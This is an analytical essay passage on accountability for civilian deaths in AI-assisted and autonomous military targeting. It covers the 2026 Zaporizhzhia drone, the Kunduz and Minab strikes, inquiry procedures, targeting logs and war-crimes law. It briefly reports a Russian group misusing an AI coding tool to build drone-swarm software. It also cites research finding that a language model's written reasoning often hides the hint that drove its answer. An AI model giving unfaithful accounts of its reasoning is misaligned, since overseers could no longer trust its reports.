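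There is much more evidence about the drone that hit a wall near a gas station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men aged 41 and 48. Kramer (2026) reported the case for The New York Times, and Meduza's *NYT* (2026) lists the reasons why Ukrainian investigators think the drone was autonomous. It flew in a group of about six drones that were transmitting no radio signals and had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. Investigators found small Nvidia computers inside. The one in the drone that hit the city was unencrypted, and they say it held images of the terrain and code showing what kinds of target it was trained to recognise. An operator apparently chose the gas station, and the drone was to pick out something like a propane tank when it arrived.

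Some of this has outside support. The reporters saw the wreckage of two of the drones and photographed the computers, and Nvidia confirmed from the photographs what they were, according to The Insider. But Meduza points out that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the article. Without an antenna, nobody could steer or recall the drone, but it could have flown to a fixed point by comparing the ground with stored images instead of choosing its own target. The evidence for target selection is the code, and the public has only the Ukrainian side's description of it. Autonomy is the most likely explanation, though an independent examination of the module would make that conclusion much more secure.

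Castellanos-Jankiewicz asks who intended the deaths, given that the operators selected a category of target and not a victim. He thinks a commander is unlikely to be prosecuted if their system kills unforeseeably while nobody is observing it, because international criminal law requires intent. He is probably right about the prosecution, but these deaths were not very hard to foresee. The operators could not have known about the wall, but they sent an explosive that nobody could call back to a gas station in a city, where there are usually people. If the station was not a military objective, choosing it was a violation whatever the software did next. The developers who trained the drone to look for propane tanks are responsible for that choice, and so is whoever approved it.

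The launch crew's superiors could also be prosecuted, at least in theory. The crew are human subordinates, so if the launch was a war crime, Article 28 applies as written. Ukraine accepts the court's jurisdiction over Russian attacks on its territory, although Russia is not a member. In 2024 the court issued arrest warrants for two Russian commanders over missile strikes on the power grid, partly on the grounds that they failed to control their forces. According to Ukraine, Russia had been testing autonomous drones in Zaporizhzhia since May. If so, senior officers had two months to learn what was happening in the tests.

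Companies further down the supply chain bear less responsibility. The module is a civilian part that costs a few hundred dollars and is available in Russia through resellers. Nvidia denies selling it there and says it cannot track every device. Software tools can end up in weapons in a similar way. The Insider's *Anthropic says it disrupted a Russia-based operation* (2026) describes a Russian group that used Anthropic's Claude Code to write and test software for a swarm of autonomous attack drones, until the company intervened. No evidence connects that group to the July attack.

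Sparrow's responsibility gap is small in Zaporizhzhia, because several people made choices that they could fairly be asked to explain. Getting them to explain is difficult because the wreckage is in Ukraine and the people who programmed and launched the drone answer only to Russia.

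## Investigating mistakes: Kunduz in 2015 and Minab in 2026

Ukraine cannot question the Russians who launched the Zaporizhzhia drone, but any armed force can order its own people to appear, question them under oath and read their records. In October 2015 an American gunship destroyed a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan. In February 2026 American missiles hit a primary school in Minab, Iran, after software had apparently recommended the site as a target. Both times, people attacked a building they had mistaken for something else. A general approved the findings on Kunduz after seven weeks, but the findings on Minab were still secret after nine months.

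### From first report to recommendations

An inquiry starts with a report that something may have gone wrong. The report can come from the unit that attacked, from analysts who compare images of the target before and after, or from a relative, a journalist or an aid group. Officers then check whether their own forces attacked that place at that time, and watch any video of it, before they judge whether the report is credible.

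If the case looks serious enough, a commander orders a formal investigation, which in the US Army follows a regulation called AR 15-6. The commander appoints an investigating officer, normally senior to the people whose conduct is in question, who takes statements, collects documents and writes findings. According to Meier and Hill (2018), in *Targeting, the Law of War, and the Uniform Code of Military Justice*, the officer must set out the facts, recommend ways to prevent a repetition, and recommend whether to hold individual soldiers accountable. A military lawyer reviews the report. The commander then accepts, changes or rejects it, and decides what to do about the people and procedures criticised in it.

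The officer who wants to learn why a mistake happened is therefore also the officer who may recommend punishing whoever explains it.

### Why safety inquiries are separate

A pilot who misread an instrument usually knows more about the error than anyone else. If an honest answer could end her career, she has good reason to say little, and American military law gives suspects the right to remain silent.

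The US Air Force holds two inquiries after a serious crash. A safety board conducts the first, solely to prevent future crashes. It can promise witnesses that the air force will not use their statements to discipline them, and it can make a similar promise to the company that built the aircraft. A second board, with different members, then writes a report for the public, the families and any court. It receives the wreckage and the flight data but not the confidential statements, so it has to interview the witnesses again. In 1984 the US Supreme Court let the air force refuse to give such statements to manufacturers that an injured pilot was suing.

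Civil aviation has a similar arrangement for errors that hurt nobody. Since 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, has collected their reports for the American aviation regulator. A pilot who reports an honest mistake within ten days can usually avoid a penalty for it. The programme has received more than two million reports.

Confidentiality means that prosecutors cannot use what the witness said and the families may never hear it. Armed forces accept this when they investigate crashes, because a faulty part or a bad procedure may kill the next crew too. But they usually investigate an attack on the wrong building only through inquiries that can end in punishment, even though the procedure that led to the attack may be just as likely to kill again.

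### Two wrong buildings

In Kunduz, the gunship's crew was looking for a compound that the Taliban held and Afghan troops planned to attack. The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières, which owned the hospital about 400 metres away, had sent the hospital's coordinates to US forces, who had put it on a list of places not to strike. But according to General John Campbell, who commanded US forces in Afghanistan, the aircraft had taken off early without its usual briefing, and after its satellite radio failed nobody could send it the list. The crew then thought a missile had been aimed at them and moved farther from the city, where their sensors were less accurate.

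The coordinates Afghan forces had supplied for the compound led the crew to an open field. The crew searched by eye for a building that matched a description relayed from the Afghans, and settled on the hospital. Meier and Hill recount that the television sensor operator then found the correct building and noted that it also matched. After several attempts to clear up the confusion, the crew settled on the hospital again. According to Campbell, they radioed its coordinates to their headquarters about a minute before they fired, but staff there, who had the no-strike list, did not notice that the coordinates were on it.

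The gunship opened fire at 2:08 in the morning and killed 42 people. MSF's first call reached US personnel at about 2:19, but the message had to pass through several levels of command, and the firing went on until 2:38.

Nobody had time to call during the attack at Minab. On the morning of 28 February 2026, in the opening hours of the American and Israeli war against Iran, the staff of the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school began sending the children home. Many parents heard that the school was closing half an hour or less before the attack, according to Airwars (2026). A teacher who was in the schoolyard said the first missile hit at around 11:16 and the second less than a minute later. Most accounts describe two missiles, though some Iranian officials said there were three. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reports that,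 according to archived pages from its website, the school was next to a compound of the Revolutionary Guards, a branch of Iran's armed forces.

The fullest account of how the school became a target comes from Bloomberg, whose reporters spoke to people involved in the Pentagon's internal review. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) summarises it. Military records still listed the school's site as a Revolutionary Guards facility. The Maven Smart System, a descendant of the Project Maven software that American forces had used in Somalia, recommended attacking the site on the first day. Some staff at Central Command, the headquarters running the war, trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Work on target lists that had taken hours in earlier conflicts took minutes. Specialists in civilian harm never assessed the site, and Bloomberg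 linked this to staff cuts and to decisions that had reduced their role. A summary in the Russian newspaper Vedomosti, *Bloomberg* (2026), adds that the military had not updated its satellite images in time.

Maven informed the attack but did not launch it. Bloomberg describes a process in which people made the decisions, and the retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a person had made the final call. Language models may also have played a small part. The New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran* reports that Claude, a model made by Anthropic, works with Maven to identify points of interest for intelligence officers but does not directly create targets. It also reports that investigators had looked at whether AI or other data tools were to blame.

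CNN's sources put more of the blame on commanders. Three said that senior officers had ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, for "expediency". According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), the software used to develop targets displayed those warnings. If so, officers trusted the system's recommendations but disregarded its warnings about the underlying data. All of this rests on anonymous sources who may want to shift blame to their superiors, the software or the budget, but the separate accounts agree that the information was out of date.

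| | Kunduz, 2015 | Minab, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapon | Gunship, more than 200 rounds in 30 minutes | Two cruise missiles, about a minute apart |
| What the attackers thought the building was | Taliban-held compound | Revolutionary Guards facility |
| Correct information they had | No-strike list at headquarters; one crew member's doubts | Alerts that the intelligence was old, according to CNN |
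| Chance to stop once it began | 19 minutes after the first call | Practically none |

Minab counts as a machine error because nobody wanted a school on the target list, though the software may have worked exactly as its designers planned. Officers compiling the list by hand from the same records could easily have included the school. In 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people after a targeting error that involved no AI. Intelligence officers had used maps that predated the embassy's move, and the databases meant to catch such errors also had the old address. Maven probably reduced the time people spent on each target, and with it the chance that someone would look at a recent picture and see a playground.

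### Seven weeks and nine months

Campbell appointed an army major general to investigate Kunduz, assisted by two brigadier generals, one from the air force and one from the army. All three came from outside Afghanistan, so that they would not be judging their own command. They and more than a dozen specialists visited the hospital and interviewed over 65 witnesses, including hospital staff, Afghan soldiers, the aircrew and people at every level of command in the country. They gathered more than 3,000 pages of evidence. They concluded that human errors had caused the attack, that failures of process and equipment had made those errors worse, and that fatigue and the pace of operations had contributed. Neither the aircrew nor the troops on the ground had known that the building was a hospital.

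Campbell approved the report on 21 November 2015, and the military published a redacted version the following April. Sixteen people received administrative punishments, but nobody faced criminal charges.

The investigation was thorough by the standards of such inquiries, but it had gaps. The report found that some personnel had broken the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict, but that this did not amount to a war crime. Lawyers still dispute that conclusion. Meier and Hill, who worked for the US Army's legal branch, point out that the investigators cited no authority for distinguishing a human error from a violation. The army's chief lawyer was worried enough to issue guidance in May 2017 on how to investigate targeting cases, so the investigation at least improved later ones. MSF had wanted an international fact-finding commission to investigate instead, but that commission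 needs the consent of the states involved, and the United States and Afghanistan never gave it.

Within a week of the Minab strike, analysts had completed the first two stages of the usual damage assessment, which check whether a weapon hit its intended target and what it did. Their results suggested that the missile was American. By 11 March the military had opened a formal investigation and planned to interview everyone involved, from the planners to those who launched the missiles, according to Michigan Public (2026). As at Kunduz, a general from outside the command led the investigation. He submitted his findings in April.

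The investigation then slowed down. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relays CNN's report that Central Command had "locked down" the interviews, so that only a few officers could read them while other commanders were still choosing targets in Iran. The third stage of the damage assessment, in which Defense Intelligence Agency analysts review all the available intelligence, had not begun by early July because nobody had ordered it.

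CNN's sources gave two explanations for that. One was the procedural reason that this review could not run alongside an independent investigation. The other was that the Pentagon wanted to avoid a repeat of June 2025, when the agency's analysts contradicted President Trump's claim that American strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear programme. The agency's director lost his job after that assessment leaked. Either or both explanations could be true. But if analysts believe the second, they have learned that it is dangerous to be candid, a fear that safety inquiries try to prevent by promising confidentiality.

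The official explanation for the delay is that the investigators had to look further. An official told CNN that the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps, according to Egypt Independent. This explanation is plausible for a faulty record, because many people could have corrected it, and old budgets and priorities may explain why they didn't. It fits less well with Bloomberg's report in October that the document had been nearly finished for months and that advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth were holding it until after the 3 November elections. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) gives the details.

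More than two dozen Democratic senators asked in July for an unclassified account and a plan to prevent a recurrence, and the Pentagon replied that the investigation was ongoing. In October Representative Jason Crow asked for a release date by the 26th. *The U.S. Strike on Minab’s Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School*, by the law professors Amann and Dannenbaum (2026), examined the legality of the strike in mid-November, still without the Pentagon's findings. The Pentagon does not appear to have released them by early December.

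### The death toll and the UN finding

Reported death tolls range from about 150 to more than 180. Iranian state media soon settled on 168 people, although CNN quotes them as reporting 168 children and 14 adults. Iranian officials told Reuters that more than 175 had died. On 9 April the prosecutor of Minab county lowered the official total to 156 after DNA tests. He counted 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a pharmacy technician and the unborn child of a teacher. Airwars identified 157 people by name, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger.

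The lower totals are more reliable. A health official said that about 40 percent of the bodies were unidentifiable at first, so early counts could easily include the same person twice. The prosecutor also had no obvious reason to make the attack look less deadly. His list overlaps almost entirely with Airwars' list, though the two are not fully independent, because much of Airwars' source material was Iranian reporting.

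A fact-finding mission that the UN Human Rights Council set up in 2022 also counted 157 dead, including 123 children. In its report A/HRC/63/61, dated 14 September 2026, it found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had "committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack" that killed or injured civilians or damaged civilian objects. Shalev (2026) quotes the passage in *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*, and Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026) reports the finding in nearly the same words. EconoTimes names a different crime, directing an attack at a civilian object. According to the Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, the mission concluded that the school was the intended point of impact and ruled out a stray missile or spillover from an attack on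 the compound next door.

That conclusion about the point of impact is consistent with the leaks from the Pentagon, which also describe missiles that hit where people had aimed them. The mission's legal conclusion is less certain. "Reasonable grounds to believe" is a much lower standard than a criminal court would apply, and the mission's findings are not binding. Two commentaries by international lawyers also criticised its reasoning. Opinio Juris' *The Iran IIFFM's Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (2026) found it unconvincing, while Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, thought the mission could have said more to make a convincing case.

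The mission wrote to the US government three times and got no answer. It could establish where the missiles landed and who died, but not what information the officers had when they approved the target. MSF had faced the same limit in Kunduz.

American officials have not given a consistent account. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, told Congress in May that the inquiry was complex because the school stood on an active cruise missile base, and he acknowledged that the explosion "correlated" with an American strike. In June President Trump said of the missile, "I don't think it was us." The White House dismissed the UN report and said that only Iran had committed war crimes. The State Department said it gave the findings no credibility. But an American official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school site had been struck.

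### What 1,300 files contain

Kunduz and Minab are unusual because they drew worldwide attention. Most reports of civilian deaths end up as a few pages in a file. Hathaway and Khan's collection of more than 1,300 American assessments from Iraq and Syria gives the best available picture of how a modern military handles such reports. Khan also visited the sites of more than 100 strikes in Iraq, Syria and Afghanistan, so she could compare some of the files with what residents said.

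Hathaway and Khan sort the targeting errors into five kinds:

- attackers misidentified the target;
- they failed to detect that civilians were present;
- a secondary explosion, such as a fuel store catching fire, spread the harm;
- civilians entered the area after the weapon was on its way;
- planners misjudged beforehand how much harm to expect.

They also list failures in the assessments, which weigh more heavily against the view that institutions handle human error well. Investigators relied on video that was too short or too blurred, or that could not show people under a roof. Strike logs were incomplete or wrong, so staff could conclude that no American aircraft had been there. Officers failed to consider credible new information, did not know the area, and overlooked publicly available facts. According to Khan's reporting for The New York Times, investigators visited the site in only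 one case and interviewed survivors or witnesses in only two. Units also investigated their own strikes. At Baghuz in Syria in 2019, an analyst watching a strike asked on a secure chat system who had dropped the bomb, and another answered, "We just dropped on 50 women and children." The ground unit that had called in the strike then carried out the assessment of civilian casualties. When the case became public two years later, Central Command acknowledged four civilian deaths and described the strike as lawful.

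Relying on video can lead officers to reject most true reports of civilian deaths. Suppose that half of 1,000 reports are true, and that video shows civilians in only one in five of the true cases, because in the rest they died indoors. It never shows civilians in the false cases. Officers see civilians in 100 of the videos and accept those reports. The remaining 900 include 400 true reports, so each has a 44 percent chance of being true. Officers who ask whether deaths are more likely than not will correctly reject all 900, including four fifths of the true reports, even if nobody lies or breaks a rule. Interviewing neighbours would change the result, but slightly changing the standard of proof would not be much of a substitute.

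Hathaway and Khan conclude that many of the errors were predictable results of a system that did too little to learn from its mistakes. A military has little to learn from if it closes most files as not credible, and it will miss recurring errors if it treats each accepted case as a separate misfortune. Their evidence is limited because the files show only what officers wrote down, and a unit may have changed its habits without recording it. The sites Khan visited were also not a random sample.

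In the published version of their article, Hathaway and Khan limit their conclusion to the period they examined, and the Pentagon did change course afterwards. In August 2021 an American drone killed ten civilians in Kabul, seven of them children. The military defended the attack until reporters showed that the driver it had targeted was an aid worker. A year later the Department of Defense adopted a plan for reducing civilian harm, which called for mapping where civilians were before an attack and analysing the risks to them in more depth. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that the Trump administration ended the programme in 2025. Current and former officials told Allam that it would almost certainly have reduced civilian harm in 2026. Some of them had presumably worked on it and would be inclined to think so, but the programme existed to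 do this kind of work, such as checking whether a building on an old list had since become a school.

So armed forces handle human error well in some inquiries but not in most. They do best when the dead are their own members, or when the victims have an organisation like MSF that can call headquarters during the attack and contact the press afterwards. An inquiry into a machine's error could fall short of the Kunduz inquiry and still be better than the typical inquiry into human error.

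### What a log can preserve

Several of the failures that Hathaway and Khan found come from missing or careless records, and software can keep records automatically. A targeting program could store each recommendation with the program's version, the source and date of each piece of data behind it, any warnings displayed, who dismissed them, and how long that person had the target open on screen. For Minab, such a log could quickly show whether CNN's sources are right about the warnings.

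Memory is much less reliable than a log. Without the altitudes that the ship's computers recorded, investigators might have believed the Vincennes crew members who remembered a descending aircraft. Witnesses may also be less forthcoming when their testimony could incriminate a friend.

Investigators can also rerun a program, as engineers could with the track of the Tornado. They can correct the date on one record and see whether the school drops off the list, or keep the data the same and see whether a different version of the software would have recommended the school. They cannot rerun a gunship crew's decision in this way, because the crew now know how the night ended. If the cause is an outdated record, engineers can search the whole database for others like it and make every copy of the program withhold any target without a recent image.

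These advantages depend on choices people make before the error. Databases often overwrite old entries, and if engineers update a program every week, the version that made the recommendation may no longer exist. An attack drone usually destroys its own memory when it explodes, and one without an antenna cannot send a copy home first. The American military could not tell Airwars which of its strikes had involved AI, so it either lacked such logs or had not linked them to its attacks. Logs also help only if somebody reads them and takes them into account. The chat at Baghuz recorded a plain statement about women and children within moments of the strike, but the assessment still contradicted it.

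A complete log may even make people less open. Officers who know that the system records every click may leave a target on the screen just long enough to seem careful before approving it, or may keep their doubts out of the chat. Airlines had this problem when they began to collect data from every flight. Many agreed with the pilots' unions to remove names and use the data only for safety, except in extreme cases. Armed forces could do the same with targeting logs, as long as a separate inquiry could still obtain what it needed to judge fault.

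### When the model cannot explain itself

A log records what went into a program and what came out. If the software follows written rules, an engineer can usually trace the steps in between. A learned model has millions or billions of numerical settings adjusted during training, and no single setting corresponds to "this is a military building". Investigators may therefore be unable to explain why it classed a school bus as a missile launcher, even with a complete record of its output.

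Asking the model does not reliably help. Language models can write fluent reasons for their answers, but those reasons may not be accurate. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this by adding hints about the correct answer to questions and looking at cases where the hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then a leading model, mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only about a quarter of the time. Newer models may do better, but an inquiry would need to confirm that before relying on their reasoning.

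People also give unreliable explanations of their own decisions. In 2005 the psychologists Petter Johansson and Lars Hall and their colleagues asked volunteers to choose the more attractive of two faces in photographs, then secretly handed them the one they had rejected. The volunteers noticed no more than about a quarter of the swaps, and many explained what they liked about a face they had not chosen. An aircrew's account of why a hospital looked like a Taliban compound could be partly invented in the same way.

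Investigators can work around this differently with people and with models. They can compare witnesses, ask them follow-up questions and find out what they knew about the place. With a model, they can vary the image one detail at a time, as testers do, to learn what its answer depends on. If the model stops detecting a launcher whenever the shadow beside the bus is removed, engineers have something to fix, even though nobody has obtained a reason in the ordinary sense. This works less well when the answer depends on many details in combination, as it often does. A father who wants to know why someone chose his daughter's school also won't learn that from such tests, and would do better to ask the people who approved the target.

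At Minab, the opacity of learned models may hardly matter. If the leaks are accurate, the file listed the site as military and the program treated it as military. It is harder to explain why experienced officers accepted the recommendation, but an ordinary inquiry is suited to finding out. In September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep control over AI-assisted decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Investigators could test that claim on the Minab records by comparing how long reviewers spent on the targets they approved with how long a proper check would have taken.

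### Secrecy

A safety board keeps its witnesses' statements confidential but sends its conclusions to everyone who flies the same aircraft. If CNN's account is right, Central Command did nearly the reverse with Minab. It withheld the lessons from commanders who were still using the same target lists, and no one has described any protection from punishment for the witnesses. Such secrecy blocks both sorts of inquiry, because colleagues can't learn from the mistake and outsiders can't judge it.

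Some of the reasons for secrecy are legitimate, and they are stronger for machine errors than for human ones. Every enemy already knows that aircrews get tired, but one who learns which shadow causes a classifier to detect a missile launcher can paint that shadow on roofs. The company that built the software may also regard its training data and design as trade secrets. A government could meet both concerns by showing the details to cleared investigators from outside the command and publishing the rest, as the US military roughly did after Kunduz. Publishing the cause that the leaks describe at Minab, an old record that nobody checked, would give an enemy very little to exploit.

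Almost everything the public knows about Maven's part in the attack comes from people inside the Pentagon who talked to reporters. Such sources existed because the process still involved many people, some of whom were unhappy about what had happened. The fewer people are involved in choosing and striking a target, the more an outside inquiry will depend on logs that only the armed force can open.

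## When a mistake is a crime

Once investigators have established who attacked what, a prosecutor has to decide whether anyone committed a crime. That depends largely on what the attacker knew and intended, not just on how many civilians died. A man who shells a school to kill the children is a murderer, but one who shells it because every source available to him described it as a barracks may have done nothing wrong. The difficult cases involve attackers who suspected the truth or would have discovered it if they had looked.

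### What the attacker believed

The usual defence is mistake of fact, a false belief about the situation. Under Article 32 of the Rome Statute, it works only if the belief removes the mens rea, or mental element, that the crime requires, so its strength depends on the charge. A sincere belief that the victims were fighters, even a foolish one, is a complete defence to a charge of knowingly attacking civilians, but a careless belief is no defence to a charge of killing through carelessness.

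Article 30 of the Statute normally requires a person to act with intent and knowledge. He intends a consequence if he means to cause it or is aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". Alex Whiting, a former prosecutor at the International Criminal Court, notes in Just Security's *Recklessness, War Crimes, and the Kunduz Hospital Bombing* (2016) that commentators and one panel of the court's judges take these words to mean near certainty. For the war crime of attacking civilians, a prosecutor also has to show that the attacker intended civilians to be the object of the attack. Talbert and Wolfendale report in *Drone Warfare, Civilian Deaths, and the Narrative of Honest Mistakes* that the law professor Adil Haque concludes from this that judges would have to acquit a soldier who never paused to consider whether he was about to harm civilians.

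Additional Protocol I has a lower threshold. It classes attacking civilians "wilfully" as a grave breach, and the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that "wilfully" "incorporates the concept of recklessness, whilst excluding mere negligence". A reckless person knowingly takes an unjustified risk of harm, while a negligent person fails to notice a risk that a reasonable person would have noticed. The tribunal regarded its reading as customary law, which also binds states that have not joined the protocol, such as the United States.

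Lawyers also disagree about whether an honest belief has to be reasonable. In 1944 the German general Lothar Rendulic devastated northern Norway because he wrongly expected Soviet troops to pursue him. An American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted him on that charge because he could "honestly conclude", from the conditions as they appeared to him, that military necessity required the destruction. According to Talbert and Wolfendale, Yasmin Naqvi thinks the case is best read as requiring a commander's belief to be both sincere and reasonable, while Marko Milanovic argues that sincerity is enough under the law of armed conflict.

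According to the Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces' *Core Criminal Law Subjects*, a mistake about something the accused must have specifically intended or known need only be honest to be a defence in American military law. A mistake about any other element of the offence must also be reasonable. In a 2001 theft case, the court held that a judge had damaged the defence by telling the panel that a serviceman must have reasonably, as well as honestly, believed he was allowed to take government property. Even where an honest belief is enough, the panel may not accept that the accused held an absurd one.

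### What he could have checked

Additional Protocol I requires attackers to "do everything feasible to verify" that a target is military. What is feasible depends on the circumstances. A patrol under fire may have a few seconds to check, while an aircraft with plenty of fuel above a quiet compound may have an hour.

At the time of the Kunduz attack, the Pentagon's law of war manual set a lower standard. It required commanders to decide in good faith on the information available to them, and it stated that they did not have to presume a person or building civilian when in doubt. An officer could meet the good-faith requirement by sincerely believing the first report he received. The Pentagon added the presumption to the manual in 2023.

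Haque proposes a stricter rule in Just Security's *What the Kunduz Report Gets Right (and Wrong)* (2016). Under it, attackers should have decisive evidence that the target is military, and the danger of holding fire should outweigh the danger of killing civilians by mistake. The rule would let a soldier act faster when someone is about to die, but it would almost never excuse skipping a check when nothing is urgent.

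An officer who skips a feasible check breaches the duty to take precautions, and his state may be held responsible. But the Rome Statute doesn't make that breach a crime in itself, so an attack can be unlawful without anyone having committed a crime.

### One attack and four states of mind

Suppose a captain orders a missile strike on a warehouse that an informant has described as an arms store. Eleven people who had fled the fighting are sheltering inside, and the strike kills them all. The attack was not urgent, and a surveillance drone ten minutes away would have shown children and washing lines at the warehouse.

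| The captain's state of mind | Rome Statute | "Wilfully", as the Yugoslavia tribunal read it | US military law |
|---|---|---|---|
| She knew that families were sheltering there | Guilty | Guilty | Murder |
| She thought it might well be a shelter, and fired without looking | Probably not guilty | Guilty | Manslaughter, or murder if she showed wanton disregard for life |
| It never occurred to her, though a careful officer would have checked | Not guilty | Not guilty | Negligent homicide, or manslaughter if she was careless enough |
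| She sent the drone, saw nothing unusual and was still wrong | Not guilty | Not guilty | Not guilty |

The last column matters most for American soldiers, because the United States normally charges its own troops with ordinary offences rather than war crimes. Military law also makes reckless endangerment an offence, even if nobody is hurt. It covers wrongful and reckless conduct that is likely to kill or seriously injure someone, and the maximum sentence is one year's confinement. The Joint Service Committee on Military Justice, which maintains the American manual for courts-martial, defines reckless conduct as showing "a culpable disregard of foreseeable consequences to others".

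A prosecutor would still have to prove which row the captain belongs in. She is the best witness to her own thoughts, and she has a strong reason to claim she belongs in the bottom row. The drone's flight log would disprove that, but perhaps nothing would show whether she had suspected the truth or never thought about it.

### The dispute over Kunduz

The US military prosecuted nobody over the Kunduz hospital attack. In the summary it published with the investigators' report, it explained that the label "war crimes" is "typically reserved for intentional acts". In Just Security's *US Government Concludes no “War Crimes” in Kunduz Strike* (2016), Sarah Knuckey, Anjli Parrin and Keerthana Nimmala point out that the 120-page report contains no analysis of what intention means in law. The term "war crime" appears once in the report, in a reference to a UN report.

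The summary's explanation is hard to defend as a statement of law, because a reckless attack can be "wilful" and manslaughter does not require intent. Margulies (2016), in *Centcom Report on the Kunduz Hospital Attack*, calls the premise inaccurate, though he agrees that the errors were not war crimes.

Haque thinks there was considerable evidence of recklessness. The crew had recently refuelled, the target was not time-sensitive, the nine people they could see were behaving normally, and some of the crew had voiced doubts. On one view, a person is reckless if he consciously takes a serious risk that no reasonable attacker would take. On another, he must also be indifferent to whether the harm happens. A crew that knew it might have the wrong building, but sincerely hoped it had the right one, could be reckless on the first view and not on the second. Haque thinks the military could have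 used the second view to defend its decision, but it made no findings about the crew's attitudes.

Margulies offers a different defence, that no one person knew enough. Headquarters had the no-strike list, the crew had doubts, and the ground commander could not see the building. Because knowledge was divided in this way and there were many separate errors, he thinks it would have been very hard to prove that any one person consciously took the risk or was a substantial cause of the deaths.

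That is persuasive for most of the sixteen people whom the military disciplined, but less so for the ground commander. Investigators found that he had "willfully violated" the rules of engagement. He said he had seen an attack on a friendly convoy, but they concluded that he couldn't have seen one from where he stood. But his violation concerned whether he could order an attack at all, and he may still have believed that the target was the Taliban's compound. Margulies notes that the military could have charged the commander with making a false official statement, but doubts that it would have been worth the effort.

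In *Was the Kunduz Hospital Attack a War Crime?* (Opinio Juris, 2016), the law professor Jens Ohlin argues that a prosecutor could make an initial case for recklessness but could not fit it under the word "intentionally" in the Rome Statute. If that word covered recklessness, he says, lawful attacks would become crimes. For example, the law allows a commander to attack ten fighters in a flat, knowing that one civilian there will almost certainly die, as long as the harm is not excessive. But knowing that someone will die is a more serious mental state than risking it, so if "intentionally" covered recklessness, it would also cover this knowledge, and the commander would have "intentionally" attacked a civilian.

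Haque replied in the comments that the commander directs this attack at the fighters, not at the civilian. A crime of recklessly attacking civilians would cover only people who disregard a grave risk that the target itself is civilian. This seems to answer the objection, at least for an offence written in those terms. Ohlin would also welcome such an offence, but he wants states to create it separately instead of having judges read it into the existing text. Cox (2020), a retired US Army lawyer, argues in *The Attack on the MSF Trauma Center in Kunduz* that recklessness should not be enough for a war crime.

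The disagreement also matters for the strike on the school in Minab. *The United States' Missile Strike on Minab Elementary School Part II* (Amann and Dannenbaum, 2026) considers American accountability for it. If, as CNN's sources say, officers dismissed warnings that their intelligence was old, they may have been reckless even if they sincerely believed that the school was a military facility.

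### When the belief comes from software

If a program classifies an ambulance as a tank, a court has to ask what the people who used, deployed or built the program believed, because the program has no belief to excuse.

When an operator accepts a decision-support system's recommendation, the question is fairly close to the ordinary one. Scharf and Bazzy (2026) observe in *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes* that the operator meant to strike the designated target, so the issue is whether relying on faulty output was a reasonable mistake of fact. On Haque's reading of the Rome Statute, even unreasonable reliance would lead to acquittal if it was sincere.

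A commander who launches an autonomous weapon may never form a belief about the ambulance. He believes something more general, such as that the weapon will attack only armoured vehicles in a certain valley that afternoon. If he is wrong, his mistake is about the machine. Bo reports in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025) that the legal scholar Paola Gaeta has questioned whether an attack that results from a system's failure counts as the user's act. It would be odd to say that a soldier had attacked someone if his rifle went off by itself in its rack. But a commander who releases a weapon to find and attack targets expects it to attack something, so it seems more natural to call the attack his and argue about what he knew.

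Three invented cases show how much depends on that knowledge.

In the first case, a lieutenant uses a program that made one wrong identification in 2,000 during trials in the same region. The program marks a vehicle as a rocket launcher about to fire. The video looks consistent with that, he has no time to consult another source, and he approves the strike. The vehicle was an ambulance with a ladder on its roof. He is not guilty under any column of the table, because his belief was sincere and he had good grounds for it. If the testers did their work properly, nobody else is guilty either.

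The result could change if a red cross was visible on the lieutenant's screen. A good test record justifies relying on a program when nothing looks wrong, but it doesn't justify ignoring contrary evidence. Because of automation bias, though, he may not have noticed the cross, which would be a defence to a crime of intent but not necessarily to negligent homicide.

In the second case, an officer knows that 10 percent of a program's recommendations are wrong, the figure reported for the software used in Gaza. He approves 100 of them without checking them. On average, ten will be wrong, and if the errors are independent, the chance that all 100 are right is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or roughly one in 38,000. He is therefore practically certain to attack someone by mistake, which looks like the near certainty that Article 30 requires.

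But the chance of error in each attack was only 10 percent, and near certainty that at least one of many attacks will go wrong does not establish intent. Even an army that errs in one of every 1,000 strikes is practically certain to err at least once in 10,000. If that amounted to intent, every large air campaign would be a crime, however careful.

Recklessness is a better test here because it depends on whether each risk was justified. If ten minutes with recent video would have caught most of the errors and there was no hurry, skipping the video is strong evidence of recklessness. But if the target was about to fire rockets at a town and no better information existed, a 10 percent chance of error might be acceptable. A superior who orders reviewers to spend 20 seconds on each target, knowing the error rate, has taken the same risk many times over.

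In the third case, a developer conceals a defect. Heller, in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), imagines a weapon that kills a group of policemen because it cannot tell police uniforms from military ones. The programmer knew this, but the officer who activated the weapon did not. Heller concludes that a court could not convict the officer but could convict the programmer of aiding and abetting a war crime.

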